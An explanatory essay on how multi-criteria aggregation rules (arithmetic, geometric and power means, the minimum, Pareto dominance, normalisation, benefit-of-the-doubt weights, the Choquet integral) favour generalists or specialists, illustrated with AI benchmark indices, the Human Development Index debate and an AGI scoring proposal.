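# How scoring rules with several criteria favour generalists or specialists

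## Profiles, criteria and overall scores

People judge countries, cars, job applicants and AI systems on several criteria at once, such as life expectancy for a country, fuel economy for a car, or skill in mathematics or coding for an AI system. A candidate's profile is the list of its scores, one per criterion. Profiles have no natural order from best to worst, so ranking candidates requires an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns their profiles into overall scores or a ranking. Taking the average is the most familiar of many such rules.

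Some scoring rules favour generalists, candidates whose scores are similar across the criteria, while others favour specialists, who have one or a few scores far above the rest. A family doctor, for example, is a generalist and a heart surgeon is a specialist. People often know in advance how the things they build will be scored, so the rule can also affect what they build.

A current example from AI testing is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of an AI model into four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the scores of the French model Mistral Large 4: 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, with a total of 26.0. The total hides the spread between categories,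 which can matter more to a buyer. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which presents an economic model of how organisations choose AI systems, finds that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are those it handles worst.

### Three profiles, three winners

Suppose three AI models take tests in mathematics, coding and writing, each with a scale from 0 to 100.

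| Profile | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 95 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 30 | 61.7 | 30 | 80 |

A is a specialist and B is a generalist. C is strong on two criteria and weak on one, so its scores are nearly as uneven as A's. The gap between the best and worst scores is 50 points for C and 55 for A.

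The mean puts C first. The minimum, which scores each model by its worst result, puts B first and C last. The maximum puts A first. All three rules are power means, a family of averages that runs from the minimum to the maximum. The same test results therefore produce a different winner under each rule, and none of the rules is a mistake in itself. A buyer who will use one model for everything, and for whom a single bad failure would be serious, has reason to look at the minimum. Someone who worries about how capable a model could be in any one field has reason to look at the maximum.

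The rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. C scores 20 points higher than B in mathematics and 15 higher in coding, but 30 lower in writing. C's total is therefore 5 points higher, so it ranks above B under the mean. Under the minimum, C's advantages do not affect its score, which is its 30 in writing.

Full compensability can give odd results. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to country indices by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, gives the example of two countries scored on inequality, environmental degradation, GDP per capita and unemployment. With equal weights, scores of (21, 1, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 6, 6) both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the first country's one high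 score makes up for the other three, which arithmetic can't settle. Intermediate rules let a high score offset a low one only in part.

### Putting scores on a common scale

In the example, a point in mathematics was assumed to be worth the same as a point in writing. Criteria often have different units, such as years of life expectancy and dollars of income, which can't sensibly be added. Anyone building an index from such criteria must first put the scores on a common scale. This step is called normalisation, and the OECD lists nine ways of doing it.

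The simplest way to make scores on different criteria comparable is to replace each score with its rank. This stops one extreme value from distorting the result, but it loses the size of the gaps between candidates. Another method, the z-score, subtracts the average on that criterion and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). One extreme score can still move the total a good deal. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score on the criterion and divides by the range between the lowest and highest, so the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1.

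Normalisation can change the ranking. Under min-max, the three profiles become roughly A = (1, 0, 0.33), B = (0, 0.5, 1) and C = (0.57, 1, 0). C still has the highest mean, at 0.52. A and B tied at 60 on the original scale, but B now scores higher, at 0.50 to A's 0.44.

B was the perfect generalist, but its scores now range from 0 to 1, because 60 was the lowest of the three mathematics scores and the highest of the three writing scores. Whether a candidate is a generalist or a specialist therefore depends on the scale. Similarly, Mistral Large 4's scores of 13.0 in science and 40.6 in knowledge work may reflect a real weakness in science, or the science tests may be harder for every model. One would need the other models' scores to tell which. Profiles A, B and C are easiest to think about as scores already on a common scale, where a 60 means the same on every criterion.

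### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Some comparisons need no aggregation rule. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores (55, 60, 50). B equals D in coding and beats it in mathematics and writing, so there is no case for ranking D above B, whatever the relative importance of the three subjects. One candidate dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

Dominance compares mathematics only with mathematics and writing only with writing, so it needs neither weights nor a common scale. Two people who disagree completely about how much each criterion matters will still agree on whether one model dominates another. Because B dominates D, any rule under which a higher score never lowers the overall result will rank B at least as high as D. The two models can still tie, as they do under the maximum, since both have a best score of 60.

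Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a slightly less demanding version of the requirement, called weak Pareto. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, where the overall ranking must place one model strictly above another whenever every criterion does. The maximum meets this condition despite the tie between B and D, because the two are equal in coding and so the condition does not apply to them.

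The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A has the best mathematics score, B the best writing score and C the best coding score, so no other candidate dominates any of them, and all three are on the frontier. D is off it only because B dominates D. Being on the frontier is no great distinction, because a candidate can get there with one outstanding score and be poor at everything else. A candidate's place also depends on who else is in the field. A new model with scores of (96, 61, 61) would dominate A and B and push both off the frontier, while C would stay on it because of its 75 in coding.

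*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from Britain's Government Analysis Function, tells analysts comparing policy options to draw up a table of every option's performance and check it for dominance before asking decision makers about their preferences. A companion document, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls for weighing the criteria against one another only if no option dominates.

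Dominance, where one candidate beats another on every criterion, becomes less likely as criteria are added. If the criteria are unrelated, each is equally likely to favour either of two candidates, and there are no ties, the chance that one candidate wins on all n criteria is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is one in four with three criteria and one in 256 with nine.

Real criteria are usually related, which makes dominance more common than the formula implies. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) cites evidence that a single general capability factor often accounts for much of language models' performance across different benchmarks. A much stronger model may well beat a much weaker one on every criterion. The scoring rule matters when neither candidate dominates, typically because they are similar in overall strength or because the criteria conflict, as speed and accuracy often do. In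 one set of logic questions that Gordienko and colleagues examined, GPT-4 answered more accurately than Qwen1.5 (0.65 against 0.49) but took longer (0.49 seconds against 0.32). Neither model dominates, so someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra time.

### Ranking, response and competition

Several fields have studied that kind of decision, for a long time with little contact between them. In France in the 1780s, Borda and Condorcet studied how to combine voters' rankings of candidates. Multi-criteria decision analysis developed from the 1960s as a branch of operations research, for choices such as where to build a power station. Statisticians and international bodies built composite indices, which combine several indicators into one figure per country. The Human Development Index has been published since 1990, and a 2006 review counted more than 160 such indices.

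The OECD points out that building a country index is formally equivalent to counting an election, with indicators in place of voters and countries in place of candidates. A theorem about voting can therefore apply to an index, but a rule that is fair to voters isn't necessarily a good way to measure development.

AI researchers came to the problem late. Benchmark suites grew broader, from GLUE, a set of language tests published in 2018, to HELM, which also measures things like robustness and efficiency, but researchers still usually ranked models by the arithmetic mean of their scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), an early attempt to bring voting rules into AI testing, argued that researchers had put great effort into creating benchmarks but little into how to combine the scores.

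This work mostly concerns which existing candidate ranks first. The candidates' profiles are fixed, so changing the rule only reorders them. What a developer builds once the rule is known is a separate question, because the profiles can then change.

The classic treatment comes from contract theory, the part of economics that studies how pay and other contract terms shape behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Both could be right, because paying for one part of a job affects both how hard people work and what they work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, see the same danger in AI, where public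 benchmarks cover only some of the capabilities that matter to society and so give developers a reason to specialise in the tasks tested.

A testing procedure that ranks systems well can therefore still create bad incentives. In Chen and colleagues' model, the designer of a leaderboard first commits to a way of testing, and developers then decide how much extra training to aim at that test. This training raises a system's score without changing its underlying quality. A procedure that would rank today's models correctly may rank next year's incorrectly, once developers have had time to respond.

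The mix of products that results when several developers compete is a separate question from the single-developer case, because users can own more than one product. Three specialists as lopsided as A, each in a different subject, might score (95, 45, 40), (40, 95, 45) and (45, 40, 95). Each has a mean of 60, so each ranks below C. But a user who has all three and sends every task to the right one gets 95 in every subject, while a user with three copies of C still gets 30 in writing. A ranking of single models doesn't measure this advantage, whatever the rule, because it comes from using the models together.

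The example optimistically assumes that the user always picks the right model. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) allow for mistakes, which are most likely when two models are close in quality. They still find that users would be best off if developers specialised in different tasks. But developers who try to maximise win rate, meaning how often users pick their model, can have an incentive to make their models more alike.

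## What averaging rewards

The arithmetic mean is the simplest kind of weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight w, and a candidate's overall score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are its scores on the n criteria. The weights normally add up to 1, so in a plain mean each of them is 1/n. Most country indices use equal weights. The OECD handbook warns that this is still a choice of weights, and that it can disguise a lack of evidence about what they should be.

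### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the weights set the rate at which gains on one criterion make up for losses on another, although index builders usually choose them to reflect importance. If mathematics has a weight of 0.5 and coding and writing have 0.25 each, a model that loses one point in mathematics can keep its total by gaining two in coding. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that in general the gain on criterion r that makes up for one lost point on criterion j is wⱼ/wᵣ. This ratio doesn't depend on the candidate's scores, so the rate is the same for a model with 10 in coding as for one with 90.

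Their example is a sustainability index that includes GDP and the percentage of species under protection. Suppose the builders decide that one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of GDP. With GDP in euros, the weight on species must be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the builders switch to GDP per person, the same trade-off might be one percentage point for €100 per person, and the ratio of the weights falls to 100, even though the builders value species as much as before.

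The weights still have to differ after normalisation. If the builders divide every figure by the highest one for that measure, €100 million is 0.1% of the highest GDP in the example, while €100 is about 0.3% of the highest GDP per person.

Munda and Nardo conclude that anyone who uses a weighted sum should ask people for exchange rates directly. An interviewer describes two countries that differ on only two criteria, then adjusts one score until the respondent finds the countries equally good. With n criteria, n − 1 such answers fix all the weights. Index builders tend to ask people what matters most instead, probably because that is much easier.

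Experts can disagree widely about how much each criterion should count. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2006), in *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis*, report a survey of 21 experts on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. Each expert divided a budget of points among the index's eight indicators, giving more points to those they considered more important. No two experts made similar proposals, and none proposed the equal weights that the UN uses.

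Exchange rates between criteria have a natural source in one case, when the criteria are kinds of task. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. If success is worth the same on every task, the weighted sum of success rates is the expected success rate over the whole job, so a user with that job has no reason to care whether a model's scores are even.

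### Specialists or generalists?

Critics of averaging disagree about whether it favours specialists or generalists. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to a measure of artificial general intelligence that averages ten cognitive abilities, because the mean "rewards specialization". The results in *CoEval* (2026), which ranks six language models in four domains, seem to show the opposite. GPT-4o-mini came first in clinical reasoning and in explaining code, Claude 3.5 Haiku in mathematical word problems, and Gemini Flash in legal analysis. The pooled ranking put Gemini Flash first, although it led in only one domain and GPT-4o-mini led in two.

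Both observations can be right, because the mean is being compared with a different thing in each. The mean depends only on a candidate's total, however the points are spread, so A (95, 45, 40) and B (60, 60, 60) tie.

B, the generalist, wins under the minimum and A, the specialist, wins under the maximum, so averaging helps the specialist when it replaces the minimum and the generalist when it replaces the maximum. Fourati is thinking of stricter rules that penalise uneven profiles. *CoEval* considers users who need the best model for one domain, and only the score in that domain matters to them.

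### Dilution and ceilings

The tie between A and B depends on their having the same total. A specialist finds it harder to keep its total up as the number of criteria grows. Suppose it leads a generalist by d points on one of n criteria and trails by an average of e points on the other n − 1. Its total is then higher by d − (n − 1)e, so it wins only if

d > (n − 1)e

Scores often have a ceiling, which limits the specialist's lead, d. If the ceiling is 100 and the generalist scores 60 on everything, the specialist can lead by at most 40 on any criterion. With three criteria, a specialist with a perfect score on one wins if it trails by an average of less than 20 on the other two. With ten criteria, it must trail by an average of less than about 4.4 on the other nine, so it has to be nearly as good as the generalist on them.

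Specialists can also win on an average much more easily when the tests are hard than when most models score near the maximum. If a generalist scores 90 on each of three criteria, a specialist can lead by at most 10 on one, so to win it must trail by less than 5 on average across the other two. If the generalist scores only 20 on each, a specialist scoring 100, 0 and 0 wins with a mean of 33.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compiles the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial and visual skills that robots need. On CV-Bench the average score is 81.7 and the best is 89.2. On RefSpatial-Bench, where a model must point to a place in an image, the average is 29.9 and the best is 72.2. In an equally weighted mean of all 12, a model with the best score on RefSpatial-Bench could trail the average by 3.8 points on each of the other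 11 and still match the average overall. The best score on CV-Bench would offset a shortfall of only 0.7 points on each of the others. Criteria with no ceiling, such as income per person, can give a specialist a far bigger lead, though min-max normalisation caps the score.

If the specialist leads by d on k criteria and trails by e on each of the rest, it wins when kd > (n − k)e. On ten criteria, a lead of 40 on three makes up for trailing by about 17 on each of the other seven. A specialist's average therefore depends heavily on how many tests cover its field. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 genomic models on 100 tasks. One of them, BioFM-265M, ranks on average 26 places better on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) than on everything else. How much this raises its average over all the tasks depends on how many of the 100 are about methylation.

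### Hidden weights

Like the number of tests per skill, the range used in normalisation can change the real weights in an average while the stated weights stay equal. Under min-max, a wider gap between the best and worst scores makes each original point worth less. Among A, B and C, the gap is 35 points in mathematics and 30 in both coding and writing, so a mathematics point counts for about 14% less than a point in the other two. This hurts A, the mathematics specialist, and is why A fell behind B after normalisation in the earlier example.

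A candidate with no chance of winning can alter these ranges. Suppose a model with scores of (60, 60, 0) enters. The range in writing doubles from 30 points to 60, which halves the value of each writing point. A's normalised mean rises from 0.44 to 0.56, while B's stays at 0.50. A now ranks above B, although neither model's raw scores have changed and the newcomer is last.

Leaving scores unnormalised gives extra influence to the tests with the widest spread. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's data, the standard deviation is 19.8 points on Where2Place, another pointing test, and 6.1 on CV-Bench. Scoring one standard deviation above the mean on Where2Place therefore raises a plain average of the original scores more than three times as much as doing so on CV-Bench.

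Near-duplicate tests have a more obvious effect. If two indicators measure the same thing, the OECD points out, that thing gets the sum of their weights. In the three-model example, the winner depends on which test appears twice:

| Duplicated test | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 | C |
| Mathematics | 68.8 | 60.0 | 66.3 | A |
| Coding | 56.3 | 60.0 | 65.0 | C |
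| Writing | 55.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | B |

B's mean is always 60, because changing the weights can't change the average of identical scores. Hidden weights directly affect only candidates with uneven scores, but B's rank can still change as the other candidates' means rise or fall.

Real suites contain such duplicates. Navasardyan and Davtyan found two pairs of benchmarks that rank models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86 (1 would mean the same order). One pair is the two pointing tests, so pointing gets two twelfths of the total weight. When they merged each pair into a single score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model for robots, dropped eight places, while the general-purpose model GPT-4o rose nine. The researchers don't present the merged ranking as the correct one, since merging is also a choice.

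A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same skill. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, two indicators of how ready firms are for online business. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but one could reasonably treat them as separate aspects of adopting the technology. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimate that about half of what their 12 benchmarks have in common is general ability to handle images and language.

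Criteria can overlap heavily. According to *BenchScope* (2026), the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models, carry the equivalent of about 1.7 independent signals. When criteria overlap this much, their weights matter most for the few models with unusual strengths.

One remedy is to make similar tests share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops this approach from a set of axioms, and *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) applies it to published AI scores. Lin and Lin give less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions closely resemble those of others, so two identical tests that resemble no others get half a weight each. To test the method, they listed some benchmarks several times. This moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 under shared weights.

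The advantage can disappear when developers report different tests. If a model has a score on only one of two identical tests, that skill counts for half as much as intended. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the tests reported for it.

Averaging over questions instead of categories has the same effect as duplication. If the mathematics test has 100 questions and the coding and writing tests have 50 each, the share of all questions answered correctly counts mathematics twice, and A wins. The imbalance can be far greater. MindCube, one of the benchmarks in Navasardyan and Davtyan's collection, has 21,154 questions, while Where2Place has 100 and would barely affect a pooled score. Artificial Analysis avoids this by fixing the weight of each category, however many evaluations it contains.

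### Balanced options that no weights can select

Sometimes no choice of weights will make a balanced candidate win. Suppose models P, Q and R score (90, 30), (30, 90) and (55, 55) on two criteria. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. With equal weights, P and Q score 60 and R scores 55. More weight on the first criterion raises P's score, and more weight on the second raises Q's, while R's stays at 55.

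R can't win under any weights because it lies below (60, 60), the midpoint between P and Q. The midpoint's score is always the average of P's and Q's scores, so at least one of those models scores at least as high as the midpoint and therefore beats R. If R had scored (65, 65), it would have won for any weight on the first criterion between about 0.42 and 0.58.

On a graph with one criterion on each axis, candidates with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and changing the weights tilts it. The winner is the last candidate the line touches as it moves outwards. A candidate in a dent in the frontier is never the last one touched, however the line is tilted. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument of this kind. R is an unsupported point, which *ParetoChat* (2026) defines as a point on the frontier that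 no weighted sum can select. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the whole frontier curves inwards, only its two ends can win.

Dents also appear when researchers train a single AI model on several tasks, usually by minimising a weighted sum of its errors. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies this for linear models. When a model is too small to fit every task well, some solutions on the frontier can't be reached with any choice of weights, especially the balanced ones. In the paper's experiments, other training methods did find balanced solutions.

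Missing R isn't a loss for someone who can use P for half of the work and Q for the other half. Even without matching models to tasks, they average 60 on both criteria, which is better than R. The problem is more serious when the buyer needs a single model, or a single bridge design. Scoring by the minimum would select R, which gets 55 against 30 for each of the other two.

### Letting each candidate choose its weights

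The "benefit of the doubt" method sets weights separately for each case being scored. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008) describe how it works for countries in *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*. For each country, a computer finds the weights that give that country the highest possible score, provided that no weight is negative and no country in the comparison scores above 1 with those weights. The resulting weights may differ considerably between countries.

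The reasoning is that a country that does well on an indicator has probably made it a priority. Governments can't blame a poor result on unfair weights, because any other weights would have made their relative position worse. The method also needs no normalisation, since the weights adjust to the units. Researchers have applied it to indices including the Human Development Index and the OECD's Better Life Index, according to *Tricks with the BoD model* (2020).

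Scoring each model with the weights that give it the highest score strongly favours specialists. A scores 1 with all the weight on mathematics, B with all the weight on writing and C with all the weight on coding, so the three models tie. Any model that is best on a single criterion scores 1, even one with results of (96, 0, 0). The dominated model D (55, 60, 50) does best with twice as much weight on coding as on writing, which gives it 0.94.

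A generalist that is not the best on any criterion has no such guarantee. In the example with the dent, P and Q both score 1, but R scores at most 0.92 even with the weights that favour it most, because its score is still a weighted sum.

Cherchye and colleagues accept that complete freedom over weights can give a country a very high score for reasons that are hard to defend, so they limit how much of the score can come from each indicator. For a knowledge economy index with seven indicators, they asked 11 experts to divide 100 points among the indicators and used the lowest and highest answers for each as its limits. Internet banking, for instance, had to provide between 7% and 22% of a country's score.

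Denmark scored 100%, Austria 91% and Germany 79%. Germany's strength was patents, which made up 27% of its score, just under the 28% limit. It was weak on the share of firms that deal with public authorities online, at 35% against Austria's 81%. That indicator made up 9% of Germany's score and 26% of Austria's. Without limits on these shares, the country with the most patents per person would have scored 100% on patents alone.

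## Geometric means and other penalties for imbalance

In a weighted sum, a candidate can offset a lost point on one criterion with a fixed number of points on another, however low the first score is. Under other rules, a candidate needs more points elsewhere to offset a lost point when the score on that criterion is already low. These rules favour generalists more than the arithmetic mean does but less than the minimum does.

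### Power means

The power mean is the best-known family of such rules. To calculate it, one raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the reciprocals (1/x) of the scores. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum score. Values of p above 1 favour specialists, and the result approaches the maximum score as p grows.

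| Model | Scores | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum (p → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 45, 40 | 60 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 40 |
| B | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 80, 75, 30 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 50.7 | 30 |

B always gets 60, because every power mean of identical scores is that score. It overtakes C once p falls below about 0.66, so even a mild penalty lets the generalist win. C has a higher total than A, but A overtakes it once p falls below about −0.5, because the worst score matters more as p falls, and A's worst score is 40 while C's is 30.

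The effect of one extra point in a subject is proportional to the score in that subject raised to the power p − 1. Under the arithmetic mean that exponent is 0, so all points count equally. Under the geometric mean it is −1, so the effect is inversely proportional to the score. A has 40 in writing and 95 in mathematics, so an extra point in writing is worth 2.4 times as much as one in mathematics. Under the harmonic mean the ratio is 5.6, and under the minimum only the point in writing counts.

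*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that generate long videos, uses the geometric mean as a compromise between the arithmetic mean and the minimum. It combines ratings of how well a video meets the specification, how consistent it is and how plausible it is. Ratings of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05) have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. The minimum would give the second video 0.05, and would still do so if its other two ratings also fell to 0.05.

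The geometric mean can also select balanced candidates that no weighted sum would select. In the earlier example of P (90, 30), Q (30, 90) and R (55, 55), R wins with a geometric mean of 55, against 52 for P and Q.

Units don't affect a ranking by geometric mean, because doubling everyone's mathematics score, for example, multiplies every candidate's result by the same factor. But the zero point matters a great deal, because a single score of 0 makes the whole result 0. In the earlier example, min-max normalisation gave A, B and C one 0 each, so all three would tie at 0. Anyone who uses a geometric mean therefore needs either a scale whose zero lies below all real scores or a small positive number to replace zeros.

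### Penalising spread and weighting combinations

The Mazziotta–Pareto index, named after the Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto, is the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for spread. If M is the mean of a candidate's scores and S is their standard deviation, the index is

M − S²/M

Researchers have used this formula for measures such as well-being and quality of life. When measuring something bad, such as poverty, they add the penalty instead of subtracting it. Applied directly to the three models, the formula gives scores of 49.7 for A, 60 for B and 53.5 for C.

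The penalty grows with any spread, including spread from an unusually high score, so an improvement can lower the index. If A's mathematics score rises from 95 to 100, its mean rises by 1.67 but the penalty rises by 1.70, and the index falls from 49.72 to 49.68. The improved model scores at least as high as the old one on every criterion but ranks below it, which can't happen with a power mean. The usual method makes this unlikely by first rescaling each indicator to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. On that scale, a country with a mean of 100 would need a score above 150, five standard deviations above average, before raising that score further lowered the index.

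Power means with equal weights and the Mazziotta–Pareto index treat every pair of criteria alike. The Choquet integral can penalise imbalance between some criteria and not others, because it has a weight for every group of criteria as well as for each criterion. In *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch gives the example of a school that marks students out of 20 in mathematics, physics and literature. The school cares more about science, so it begins with weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2.

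| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted mean | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science specialist | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| Literature specialist | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| All-rounder | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.62 | 14.9 |

The weighted mean ranks the science specialist first, although the school wants to favour students with no weak subject. Grabisch attributes this to the overlap between mathematics and physics, which makes the weighted mean count much the same talent twice.

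The Choquet integral can correct for this. Mathematics and physics have a weight of 0.45 each, but the pair has a weight of only 0.5. Literature has a weight of 0.3 on its own, and a pair of literature and either science has 0.9, because few students are equally good at both. All three subjects together have a weight of 1.

The calculation works upwards from a student's lowest mark. The science specialist has at least 10 in every subject, which gives 10 × 1 = 10. The next 6 points, from 10 to 16, are in mathematics and physics only and add 6 × 0.5 = 3. The last 2 points are in mathematics alone and add 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, for a total of 13.9. The all-rounder gets 14 for having at least 14 in every subject, plus 0.9 for one further point in both physics and literature, for a total of 14.9.

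These weights penalise imbalance between science and literature but reward it within science. A student with 20 in mathematics, 12 in physics and 10 in literature would score 14.6, while a student with 16 in both sciences and 10 in literature would score only 13.

The drawback is that a designer has to choose 2ⁿ − 2 weights for n criteria, which is 6 for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. Grabisch describes ways to estimate the weights from data or questionnaires, but considers none of these methods fully satisfactory.

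### The Human Development Index

In 2010 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so the index shows what such a change does in practice. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Before averaging them, UNDP puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 between fixed bounds, using the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich.

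Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, explained that the old formula assumed perfect substitutability, so an improvement in health counted the same however healthy the country already was. But he argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion objected to the value the new formula implicitly placed on a year of life. He calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, it was $0.51, so a policy that raised average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would raise the country's index. In the richest countries the figure was about $9,000.

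With a geometric mean, the income that makes up for a lost year is approximately

Y × ln(Y/Y₀) / (L − L₀)

where Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are their lower bounds. Zimbabwe's income was $176 and the lower bound was $163, so ln(Y/Y₀) was only about 0.077. Zimbabwe was much further above the lower bound in life expectancy than in income. A formula that favours balance therefore gave it a great deal of credit for extra income and very little for longer lives.

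The arithmetic mean also implied a higher value for a year of life in rich countries, because the index uses the logarithm of income, but that value rose only in proportion to income. Average income in the richest country was 460 times Zimbabwe's, but under the geometric mean the implied value of a year of life there was more than 17,000 times Zimbabwe's. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value in all but eight of 169 countries.

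Rodríguez replied to an early version of this criticism that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning the conditions they have for leading a life they value, not social welfare. He thought the enormous ratio reflected how little extra income adds to those capabilities in a rich country. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion agreed that perfect substitutability had been a flaw, but replied that UNDP couldn't treat trade-offs as irrelevant, because substitution is all about trade-offs. He preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds the results, so the contribution of a year of life doesn't depend on the country's income.

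Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, called for a return to the arithmetic mean, arguing that an extra year of life should count the same in every country. He also noted that a country with scores of (0.5, 0.4, 0) has a geometric mean of 0, which stays at 0 even if its life expectancy score rises to 0.8. Zimbabwe came close to this situation. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that it would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

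Fleurbaey (2018) defended the geometric mean in *On Human Development Indicators*. He thinks an extra year of life should add more to a country's index where income and education are higher, because anyone would rather live that year in good conditions than in poverty. This doesn't make saving lives in poor countries less urgent, because priority for the poor belongs in a later step, when someone combines the national scores into a world assessment and gives extra weight to the worst off. UNDP publishes no such assessment, which Fleurbaey thinks may have caused the confusion.

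His argument explains why a year might add less to the index of a very poor country, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 51 cents. That figure depends heavily on the lower bound for income. With a bound of $100 instead of $163, the same formula would give about $3.80. Fleurbaey himself says that the choice of zero needs either very strong arguments or checks with other values.

The switch to a geometric mean barely changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.9991, and they order only about 1% of pairs of countries differently. Sub-Saharan Africa's average fell from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%. High-income countries usually also have long life expectancies and good schooling, so most profiles are too even for the penalty to move them far. The choice of formula has a much larger effect on how much a government can raise its index by improving health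 instead of income.

### A score for artificial general intelligence

AI models have much more uneven profiles than most countries. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, tests each with tasks like those psychologists give people, and weights each at 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

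| Ability (0–100) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but 0 on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

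Fourati changes the aggregation rule instead. He calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so the final score reflects a range of views about how far strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. GPT-5's score falls from 58% (he starts from a figure one point higher) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

Nearly all of GPT-5's fall comes from one score, its 0 in long-term memory storage. Its other nine abilities have an arithmetic mean of 63, a geometric mean of 58 and a harmonic mean of 53, so the imbalance among them lowers its score fairly little. Including the tenth drops the geometric mean to 16 and the harmonic mean to almost 0.

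Even GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on an arbitrary constant. A zero in any ability would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of a full score. The tests are too coarse to distinguish that from 1%. With ten abilities and one zero, every tenfold increase in the floor raises the geometric mean by 26%. A floor of 1% would lift GPT-5's mean to 39 and its final score from 24 to about 36.

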